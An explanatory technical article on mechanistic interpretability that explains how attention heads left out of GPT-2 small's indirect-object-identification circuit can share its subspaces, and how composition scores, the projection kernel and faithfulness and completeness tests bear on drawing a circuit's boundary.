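# Attention heads outside a circuit that share its subspaces, and how to draw a circuit's boundary

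## What is a circuit, and how does a head come to be left out of one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network compute its outputs. Researchers in the field often explain one behaviour of a language model with a circuit, a small subset of the model's components that they claim produces that behaviour. The components are mostly attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

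When researchers name some heads as a circuit, a recurring problem is that heads they left out turn out to carry the same information in the same directions of the model's internal state. How this can happen depends on what a head does and how researchers decide which heads to name.

### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, 124 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every token position. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

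Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative. A head in layer 9 can therefore read what a head in layer 3 wrote, even if no component in between passes it on.

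Two kinds of component add to the stream. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each token position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Researchers label them by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

The work of a head splits into two parts. Its query-key part settles where the head looks: it computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position the head can look at, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. Its output-value part settles what the head writes once it has looked there. In symbols, the head adds to position *i* the vector

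$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, the attention weights $A_{ij}$ come from the queries and keys and sum to one over *j*, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ make up the output-value part. In GPT-2 small $W_V$ squeezes the 768 numbers down to 64 and $W_O$ expands them again. Everything that one head writes therefore lies in a subspace, a limited set of directions, of at most 64 dimensions. As Elhage and colleagues point out, two heads can easily write into disjoint subspaces and never interact. They can also write into the same one, and then a later head that reads from it receives the sum of the two contributions.

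### Circuits, and ways to take a head out

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". John is the subject, and his name appears twice, at positions S1 and S2. Mary is the indirect object (IO). The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to", whose position is called END. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The task is still widely used, and *Measuring Affinity between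 Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for circuit analysis.

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To run a circuit by itself, they ablate (knock out) every node outside it and read the resulting logits. The definition therefore depends on what they choose to substitute for an ablated node's output.

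Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is the simplest choice, but zero is an arbitrary value for a component whose output is normally far from it, and later components may depend on its average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some set of prompts. Resample ablation puts in the component's output from another prompt, and the experimenter repeats this with many prompts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that resample ablation averages the effects of inserting these outputs, whereas mean ablation averages the outputs before inserting them.

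Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep whatever is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, so the choice of prompts matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". If they had averaged over IOI sentences, the average would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. They also averaged within each template to preserve the sentence's grammar.

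Activation patching swaps information rather than removing it, as ablation does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first, and saves its activations. They then run the model on the second prompt, overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this for each component in the model. With the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", this finds components that deal with the landmark. It doesn't find components that handle the English language, or the fact that the answer is a place, because they do the same thing on both prompts.

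What a swap shows also depends on its direction. Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run shows which ones are necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the clean prompt into a corrupted run shows which are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which either of two components can do the job alone. Corrupting one leaves the other working, so a sweep that corrupts one component at a time shows no effect for either.

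An ordinary patch also has a blurred effect, because everything downstream of the patched head changes with it. A head in layer 3 may move the output only by way of a head in layer 8. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for their search, isolates the direct route from one "sender" head to a chosen "receiver". It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the IOI sentence and save every activation.
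2. Do the same on the sentence with three unrelated names.
3. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output taken from run 2 and all other heads frozen at their values from run 1, and record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the IOI sentence a last time, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it recompute normally.

The average fall in logit difference over more than 200 sentence pairs measures how much the route matters. The MLPs are recomputed in the third run, so a head's influence through an MLP counts as part of its direct route.

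### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues began their search at the end of the model, patching each head at END in turn with the logits as receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads contribute to the right answer. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the difference.

Wang and colleagues found that the first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. They then computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. These heads copy the name they attend to, so they are called Name Mover Heads. The other two, the Negative Name Mover Heads, do the same with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that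 they help the model hedge to avoid a high loss when it is wrong.

To find out why the name movers attend to Mary rather than to John, Wang and colleagues made the name movers' queries the next receiver. A head's attention also depends on its keys, but they reasoned that Mary's name comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. They act at END and attend mostly to S2, John's second appearance. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to John and less to Mary. The four are called S-Inhibition Heads because they turn the name movers' attention away from the subject.

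These heads write one signal for which name to avoid and another for the position where that name first appeared. The researchers separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences in which one signal or the other was reversed or scrambled. The resulting logit difference was close to $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, with a mean error of 7% of the normal value. Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 when the name is an unrelated one. The position signal therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal.

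The S-inhibition heads write information about the position of S1 but attend to S2, so some earlier head must already have moved that information from S1 to S2. The third round of patching therefore used the values of the S-inhibition heads as the receiver, and it identified four heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 to S1. These are Duplicate Token Heads, which detect that a token has occurred before. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to the token just after S1, as induction heads do. Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads in smaller models. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head attends to B when A appears again. Patching the keys of the S-inhibition heads added three more heads with vaguer attention patterns, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9.

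An induction head can find the token after S1 only if that token's position holds information about which token came before it. Patching into the induction heads' keys at that position identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the preceding token and copy it forward. Finding these Previous Token Heads traced the circuit back to the early layers.

Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers to check whether other heads would take over their function, and added the eight that did to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads.

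| Class | Heads | Route on which the search found them |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | to the logits |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | to the logits, with opposite sign |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | to the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0; 0.10 | to the S-inhibition heads' values; the last through their keys |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; 5.8, 5.9 | to the S-inhibition heads' values; the last two through their keys |
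| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | to the induction heads' keys |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | to the logits, after removal of the name movers |

### Where the selection happened

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give a figure of 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and a head belongs to the circuit only at the position where it performs its function. By either count, most heads are outside the circuit. They were left out because they fell below a threshold in this particular search, and nobody showed that their effect was zero.

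For most of the classes, Wang and colleagues used their judgement, keeping the heads whose effect was "large" or "significant" without giving a numerical threshold. For the backup heads they set a threshold of 2%, and they say they "arbitrarily chose" the eight heads that exceeded it and belonged to no other class. They report that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. Some of these heads already had a slight positive effect on the output before the knockout, but the first round of the search left them out because they looked negligible next to the three name movers.

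Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the search on the larger GPT-2 medium and found the same kinds of head. To draw their circuit, they kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. This rule fixes the number of heads in advance, however steeply the effects fall off after the last head kept. The effects probably fall off gradually in GPT-2 medium, at least near the output, because Merullo and colleagues found that many heads in the last third of the model contribute to the copying.

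A head can also be left out because nobody traced the inputs of the heads it feeds. Wang and colleagues traced what feeds the queries of the name movers, but they report no corresponding search for the negative name movers. Merullo and colleagues ran that search in GPT-2 medium, on its one active negative head, 19.1. The heads that steer it (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9) hardly overlap with those that steer the ordinary movers. I would not assume that GPT-2 small has the same arrangement, since its negative heads attend to a different name, but the result shows how much the heads found in a search depend on which receivers are traced.

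The list also depends on how the search measured importance. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the difference between them, so the search would miss it even if it helps the model predict that a name comes next. The search would also miss a head that writes the same thing whatever the names are, because the comparison sentences have the same grammar as the originals. Since the search corrupted one head at a time, two heads that can stand in for each other may both have looked unimportant.

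Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of their search from the start and concentrated on attention heads, because only heads move information between positions, which the task requires. Knocking out components one at a time can miss those that matter as a group. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name.

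The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* puts the number of heads in the circuit at 28 rather than 26, in the same seven classes. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a later study of the task, uses a pool of heads in GPT-2 small that includes 6.1, 9.3 and 9.5, none of which is among the 26. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) instead follows signals upstream from the heads that receive them, and this search may not keep the same heads as one that ranks them by their effect on the output.

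*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) describes a stricter standard that would remove the need for a cutoff. A hypothesis lists the paths through the model that matter for a behaviour on a given dataset. The test feeds a different input to all the other paths and measures the average change in the output, called the average unexplained effect. Under the strict standard, the output should not change at all on any input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this too stringent for modern networks, because meeting it requires either narrowing the dataset severely or counting nearly every component as important. A circuit small enough to understand will therefore usually leave out something that affects the output.

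Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give an example of how large that effect can be, using induction in a model with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. In the textbook account, the induction heads in the second layer read the token they copy directly from its original vector, not through the first-layer heads. This account of the value input scored 64.1%, on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do not matter and 100% is a perfect match in loss on every example. But several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, and so write a transformed version of the same token into the residual stream. When the researchers added the eight paths that run through first-layer heads in this way, the score rose to 86.2%.

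## How do heads come to share a subspace?

In the induction example, the extra first-layer heads mattered because the induction heads read everything accumulated at a position, whichever component wrote it. Every head in a transformer does this because of how attention is computed.

### A later head reads a total

Take the name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, working at END in the sentence about Mary and John. Leaving aside bias terms and normalisation, its preference for Mary's position over John's is a difference between two attention scores:

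$$s = \tfrac{1}{8}\; x_{\text{END}}^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\,(x_{\text{Mary}} - x_{\text{John}})$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the query at END and the keys at the names, and each reduces 768 numbers to 64. The factor of 1/8 is a standard scaling by the square root of 64. If the keys stay fixed, everything in the formula except $x_{\text{END}}$ collapses into a single vector $r$, so that $s = r \cdot x_{\text{END}}$. The stream at END is a sum, so the score splits into one term for each earlier component:

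$$s = r\cdot e \;+\; \sum_{h} r\cdot o^{h} \;+\; \sum_{m} r\cdot m$$

Here $e$ is the original vector at END, $o^h$ is what head $h$ wrote there, and the last sum runs over the outputs of the MLPs. For head 9.9, the middle sum has 108 terms, one for each head in layers 0 to 8. The score depends only on the total, so one S-inhibition head that writes 3 units along $r$ has the same effect on 9.9 as ten outside heads that write 0.3 each.

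The vector $r$ always lies within the 64 dimensions that $W_Q$ reads. Anything an earlier head writes at right angles to those dimensions has no effect on the query. Because $s$ is a difference, an output that raises the scores of both names equally doesn't change $s$.

Keys and values, like queries, are linear functions of the residual stream, so a later head can receive a sum through its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these routes Q-, K- and V-composition, and the IOI circuit has all three.

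Contributions to the attention score add up as long as only the query side or only the key side changes. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira) gives the full expansion, which also has a term that multiplies what earlier heads wrote on the query side by what they wrote on the key side. The contribution of a head at END can therefore depend on what other heads wrote at the names.

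Normalisation complicates the sum slightly, because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each head reads it. A large output from one component therefore shrinks the share of all the others. Removing a head deletes its term from the sum and also rescales the remaining terms.

### Why overlap is unavoidable

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 64 output dimensions each, or 9,216 in total, but the residual stream they write to has only 768. Twelve heads, the number in one layer, could fill the stream with mutually orthogonal subspaces, so from the second layer on, some heads have to overlap. By the time head 9.9 reads the stream, 108 heads have written to it, nine times as many as could fit without overlap. The MLPs add to the crowding. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

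"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares the dimensions of the residual stream to memory or bandwidth that is likely to be in very high demand. It also reports hints that some heads and neurons clear space by reading the information in a set of directions and writing its negative. An outside head can therefore lower the total along a direction as well as raise it, and the contributions of many outside heads may partly cancel.

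This counting argument proves only that some heads can't be at right angles to all the others. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space are not quite perpendicular, but they almost never have a whole direction in common. A head also adds only one vector at each position, so it doesn't use all 64 of its dimensions at once.

Training probably produces more overlap than crowding alone would. If a later head already reads a direction to determine which name to avoid, any earlier head with relevant information can reduce the model's error by writing along that direction. Ordinary training does not reserve the direction for a single head to write to.

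### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two heads named in a circuit write 3.0 and 2.5 along $r$, and eight outside heads write 0.3 each. The outside heads supply 2.4 of the total of 7.9, or 30%. Suppose also that the later head attends only to Mary's and John's positions. The softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, then reduces to the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let $z$ be half the total.

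| Heads that write along the direction | Total | Attention to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7.9 | 0.981 |
| The two named heads | 5.5 | 0.940 |
| All except the strongest | 4.9 | 0.921 |
| The weaker named head alone | 2.5 | 0.777 |
| The eight outside heads alone | 2.4 | 0.769 |
| None | 0 | 0.500 |

The full model gives Mary 0.981 of the attention, and the circuit of two named heads gives her 0.940. The circuit lacks 30% of the signal, but a researcher who compared only these two figures would think it almost complete. Removing the strongest head from both lowers the model's figure to 0.921 and the circuit's to 0.777, so the gap grows from about 0.04 to about 0.14. With both named heads removed, the model still gives Mary 0.769, while the circuit has no signal left and splits its attention evenly.

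The outside heads write 0.3 each throughout. The gap grows because the logistic curve is nearly flat close to 1. Its slope, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, is 0.019 when the attention is 0.981 and 0.173 when it is 0.777, so the same small change in input moves the attention about nine times as far at the lower value. When the attention is saturated near 1, the outside heads have little visible effect until something else is missing. They may then look like backup heads that have taken over the missing head's work, although their outputs haven't changed.

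Saturation also affects searches that ablate one head at a time. Removing a single outside head from the full model lowers the attention from 0.981 to 0.978, a drop smaller than almost any threshold. Eight such drops add up to 0.024, but removing all eight heads together lowers the attention by 0.041.

Elhage and colleagues describe a similar problem with methods that measure importance by gradients, or how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated and the gradient on the key is small. These methods then assign little importance to the token before the attended one, although the head attends there because of the match on that earlier token.

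The figures for the named heads alone are correct only if an ablated head contributes nothing. If the outside heads each wrote 0.3 whatever the names were, mean ablation would preserve their combined 2.4, and the circuit would match the model in every comparison.

### Looking for overlap in the weights

The terms $r \cdot o^h$ come from running the model on a prompt. Researchers can also search the weights for heads that could affect one another on some prompt. *Formalizing composition*, a LessWrong post, explains that two matrices can communicate when the subspace that one writes to overlaps with the subspace that the other reads from. Measuring this overlap is harder than stating the condition.

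Elhage and colleagues proposed the measure now known as the composition score. Write $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ for everything a head does to the content it moves, and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the way it compares positions. For an earlier head $h$ and the queries of a later head $h'$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CS}(h \to h') = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h'\top}\, W_{OV}^{h} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h'} \rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h} \rVert_F}$$

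where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The version for keys drops the transpose, and the version for values uses $W_{OV}^{h'}$ instead. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one can write, and it can't exceed 1.

Even unrelated heads score slightly above 0. If the directions of two heads in GPT-2 small were unrelated, the squared score would average 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

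The measure was applied to a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The first diagram showed only one first-layer head, a previous-token head, feeding the induction heads, but a library used to produce it had a bug. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

The score is less useful in GPT-2 small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried it on pairs of heads already known to interact in the IOI circuit and found that these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. They then split each head into simpler parts with the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum:

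$$W = \sum_{i} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

For a head's matrix $W_{OV}$, each term is a component that reads along one direction $v_i$ and writes along one direction $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 components. Merullo and colleagues number them from zero in order of strength, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest component of head 8.6. They compute a composition score for each component.

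A little algebra shows why the split helps. The squared score of a whole head is a weighted average of the squared scores of its components:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W', W)^2 = \sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_k s_k^2}\;\mathrm{CS}(W', s_i u_i v_i^\top)^2$$

If the later head reads one component strongly and hardly reads the other 63, the average can bury the one that matters.

### Channels of one or two dimensions

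With this refinement, the known connections stood out because each S-inhibition head had one component that matched the queries of head 9.9 far better than its others did. For head 8.6, component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. Merullo and colleagues call such a narrow path between heads a communication channel, a term from Elhage and colleagues.

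To test whether the model uses the inhibition channel, they edited the weights by setting one component's strength to zero, then ran the model on IOI sentences. They measured the effect with an inhibition score, the attention that head 9.9 gives to Mary minus the attention it gives to the first John. Removing the best-matching component of a single S-inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, but editing head 7.3 on its own had little effect.

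The small size of these effects fits the summation argument, because each edit left the other three S-inhibition heads in place. A larger edit in the same study gives a better idea of how much the channel carries. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-matching component of each S-inhibition head and deleted the other 63, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept each head's strongest component instead, it fell to 0.04, so the direction in which a head writes most strongly was not the one that mattered to 9.9. Still, more than half of the inhibition score depended on components other than the best-matching ones.

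They also replaced a head's output with a chosen point on the line its component writes along. Moving the point one way made head 9.9 attend less to the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made the head attend less to the second, regardless of which was the subject. The replacement vector came from the weights and contained no information about either name. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads send a signal about position.

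The channel from the duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads has two dimensions, made up of components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. On long strings of random tokens, these two directions separated tokens that had occurred before from those that had not. Adding or removing this signal at one of the names changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

Heads can share a channel without writing along the same line. Merullo and colleagues took one component from each of three S-inhibition heads and treated them as the axes of a three-dimensional subspace. Head 9.9 reads all three components. When the sentence contained two names, moving along one axis was enough to redirect 9.9's attention. A harder task required all three axes. Its prompts list several objects and then repeat all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. In this task, a single component could draw 9.9's attention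 only to the first or the last object.

In the three-dimensional subspace, each object had its own region. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects. When Merullo and colleagues set the components to the region for the right answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. They take this as evidence that the model has learned to represent the space but doesn't reliably select the right region, and that the space has a limited capacity.

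Channels this narrow don't account for every connection. Merullo and colleagues found no component that stood out in the connection between the previous-token head 4.11 and the keys of the induction head 5.5. This may be because the connection has to carry more information. One direction is enough to encode a choice between the first and second name, but encoding the identity of the preceding token, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000, probably takes many.

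Pythia-160m, a model similar in size to GPT-2 small, also has an inhibition channel. Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head, 6.6, that affects the mover head 9.5 mainly through one component, 6.6.2. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from its training, so the researchers could add the component from the fully trained model to earlier versions. Inhibition became stronger when they added it and weaker when they subtracted it.

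### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues deal with the noise in the composition score differently. They object that the score gives most weight to the directions in which a head's matrices are strongest, and that rewriting the weights can change it substantially even when the model's output stays the same. Their alternative, the projection kernel, compares directions without weighting them by strength.

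It builds on principal angles, which extend the idea of an angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to the 64th. The projection kernel adds up their squared cosines:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$$

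The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of $U'$ do the same for the other. For instance, the first subspace could be the one that an earlier head's $W_O$ writes to, and the second the one that a later head's $W_Q$ reads from. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 64 for identical ones. If the subspaces share some dimensions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, the result is the number of shared dimensions.

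Two random subspaces score about 5.3 out of 64 on average, because the norm on the right adds up 64 × 64 squared cosines that each average 1/768. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a formula for the spread of these scores, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. They warn against using it as a significance test because the scores of real heads vary more, even for pairings that look close to random.

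The baseline matters for channels like those in *Talking Heads*. If an earlier head and a later one shared exactly one direction and were otherwise unrelated, the expected score would rise only from 5.3 to about 6.2. A kernel that treats all directions alike is poorly suited to finding a one-dimensional signal, as is the composition score when applied to whole heads.

The two measures largely agree across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. A researcher looking for the heads outside a circuit that are most closely connected to it would therefore get quite different lists depending on the measure.

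Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the projection kernel with the composition score by testing how well each picked out heads with known roles in the IOI task. They used 36 labelled heads, more than the 26 in the original circuit, mainly because they added previous-token and induction heads. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be roughly 0.25 for a random one here. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The kernel also did better in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

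This test treats the published labels as correct, so a measure scores worse if it detects an outside head that really does share a subspace with the circuit. Even with the kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues' diagram of the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each of the three routes (queries, keys and values) contained 52 heads, 30 of them unlabelled. Of the 60 connections, 18 joined two labelled heads and 24 joined a labelled head to an unlabelled one. The diagram also missed some known connections, so a low score doesn't rule out an interaction.

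Other results from the kernel suggest that training, and not just crowding, brings heads into the same subspaces. The S-inhibition head 8.10 scores highly with the queries of the name mover 9.6 and the backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6. Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared weights of the same kind, such as two heads' output matrices. A random pair from the same class overlapped more than a random other pair about 81% of the time, averaged over classes and kinds of weight.

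The most connected head in their diagram, head 4.7, isn't in the IOI circuit. Through its values, it reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and it writes to directions that many later heads read. Yamagiwa and colleagues identify it as an Identity Head, one that attends mostly to its own position. That description slightly overstates its self-attention, since in their test head 4.7 put an average of 0.358 of its attention on its own position, compared with 0.966 for head 0.3, the clearest example.

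An Identity Head could pass information from earlier heads to later ones, but that information is already in the stream and would reach the later heads anyway. Yamagiwa and colleagues say further work is needed to separate what head 4.7 adds from what the stream already carries. The kernel also can't show whether 4.7 strengthens or weakens a signal. Squaring the cosines discards their sign, so a head that erased what earlier heads had written could have the same scores.

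### From overlap to contribution

A high score for a pair of heads is evidence only that their weights overlap, so the earlier head could affect the later one on some input. It doesn't show that the earlier head writes along the relevant direction during a particular task. To do so, the head has to attend to a position whose content lies along the directions it reads, and its output has to have a part along $r$. A head can have a component perfectly aligned with head 9.9 and still write nothing along that direction on IOI sentences.

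Even a head that writes to the shared subspace contributes to the task only if a later head uses its output. Another head may cancel that output, or the later head's attention may already be saturated. Researchers can find overlap from the weights alone, and they can trace signals on actual prompts to see which heads write them. To show that a head contributes, they have to intervene on such prompts.

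A head can overlap strongly with a circuit's subspace and still contribute little to the task, as head 8.3 in GPT-2 small does. Merullo and colleagues searched every head before layer 9 for components that match the queries of head 9.9. Four heads outside the IOI circuit stood out: 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3. Component 8.3.0 had the highest score of any head in the model, higher than every S-inhibition head. Yet removing it lowered the inhibition score on IOI by less than 0.01. For comparison, a 7–14% fall from the normal average of 0.7 is about 0.05 to 0.10.

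Head 8.3 seems to have a different role. In ordinary text it often attends to an earlier word that could plausibly come next. Merullo and colleagues tested this with 84 verb-noun pairs. After a sentence such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", 8.3 gave the noun about 35% of its attention if it suited the verb and about 5% if it didn't. They suspect that 8.3 directs 9.9 to relevant words to copy, but the evidence is weak. When they added a large multiple of the component's output direction to the stream, 9.9's average attention to the word that 8.3 had picked out rose only from 9% to 12%, and the effect varied between examples.

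It would be reasonable to leave head 8.3 out of the IOI circuit based on these figures. However, Merullo and colleagues removed its component while all four S-inhibition heads were still working, which is when a small contribution is hardest to detect. Its effect might be larger if those heads were ablated first.

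## What do the standard tests reveal about the heads left out?

Retesting head 8.3 with the S-inhibition heads removed would be a small-scale version of a test that Wang and colleagues ran on their whole circuit. They judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

### What each criterion measures

All three criteria use $F(C)$, the average logit difference over IOI sentences when everything outside the circuit $C$ is mean-ablated. Let $M$ be the full model, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit without a set of components $K$.

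A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, which means that the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The gap is the combined effect of all the outside heads, measured while every head in the circuit is working. A small gap is only weak evidence that the outside heads do nothing. Some may raise the logit difference while others lower it, or a later head's attention may already be saturated, as in the worked example above. The formula also compares two averages, so a circuit that scores too high on half the sentences and too low on the rest can have no gap at all.

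To show what faithfulness can miss, Wang and colleagues imagine a model that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, joined by an OR, so the model succeeds if either one works. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ has a perfectly faithful circuit and has missed half of the mechanism. The remedy is to remove the same components from the circuit and the model, then compare them again. A circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

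$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of $C$. Setting $K = C_1$ exposes the omission, because the circuit then has nothing left while the model still has $C_2$.

When $K$ is the whole circuit, the score compares an empty circuit with the outside heads working alone. With a smaller $K$, it measures what the outside heads add while part of the circuit still works.

A high score shows that something outside the circuit matters, but it doesn't identify which head. The missing component may even be a head already included in the circuit, acting at a token position outside it. It can't be an MLP, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in both the circuit and the model.

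A circuit that included every head in the model would be faithful and complete, so the third criterion guards against padding. A circuit is minimal if, for every component $v$ in it, there is some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. In the OR example, $C_1$ and $C_2$ together pass this test. Removing a component of $C_1$ does nothing at first, but after $C_2$ is gone the same removal breaks the circuit. Minimality applies only to heads that are already in the circuit, so it can't reveal anything about an outside head.

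### How the IOI circuit scored

These scores are for the 26-head circuit in the 2022 preprint. In the abstract of the conference version, Wang and colleagues count 28 heads but give no scores, and the larger circuit's scores could differ.

The circuit's logit difference is within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. But in Wang and colleagues' table of minimality tests, the intact circuit has a logit difference of 2.62, or 74% of the model's. This makes the 87% less certain, and figures from that table are best compared only with one another.

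Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads. It has the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads, but no backup or negative name movers. Its gap is only 0.1, so it is more faithful than the larger circuit.

Cancellation probably explains much of this. In the minimality table, removing both negative heads from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's. The naive circuit omits both these heads and the backup heads, most of which raise the logit difference, so the two omissions partly offset each other.

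A full test of completeness would require trying every subset of the circuit, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The researchers tried only ten random sets, each class of heads, and sets built one head at a time by a greedy search for large gaps.

| | Full circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 13 |
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random sets or whole classes removed | Small gaps | Model scores much higher than the circuit |
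| Greedy sets removed | Gaps of up to 3.09 | Similarly large gaps |

Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads suggested that the full circuit was complete. The greedy search then found a few heads whose removal from both the circuit and the model left a gap of 3.09 between the two logit differences. This gap is 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so it is almost as large as the gap between a working model and one with no preference between the names. (The faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence.)

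Wang and colleagues list four greedy sets, each containing four to seven heads from several classes. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues found no clear meaning in these combinations. The sets may mix classes because outside heads contribute a little at each stage of the circuit, so the gap becomes large only when several stages are damaged at once.

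The worst case may be larger than 3.09, because the search considered only ten randomly chosen heads at each step. According to the text, the search maximises the incompleteness score, but the printed pseudocode selects the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, which is not necessarily the head that most widens the gap.

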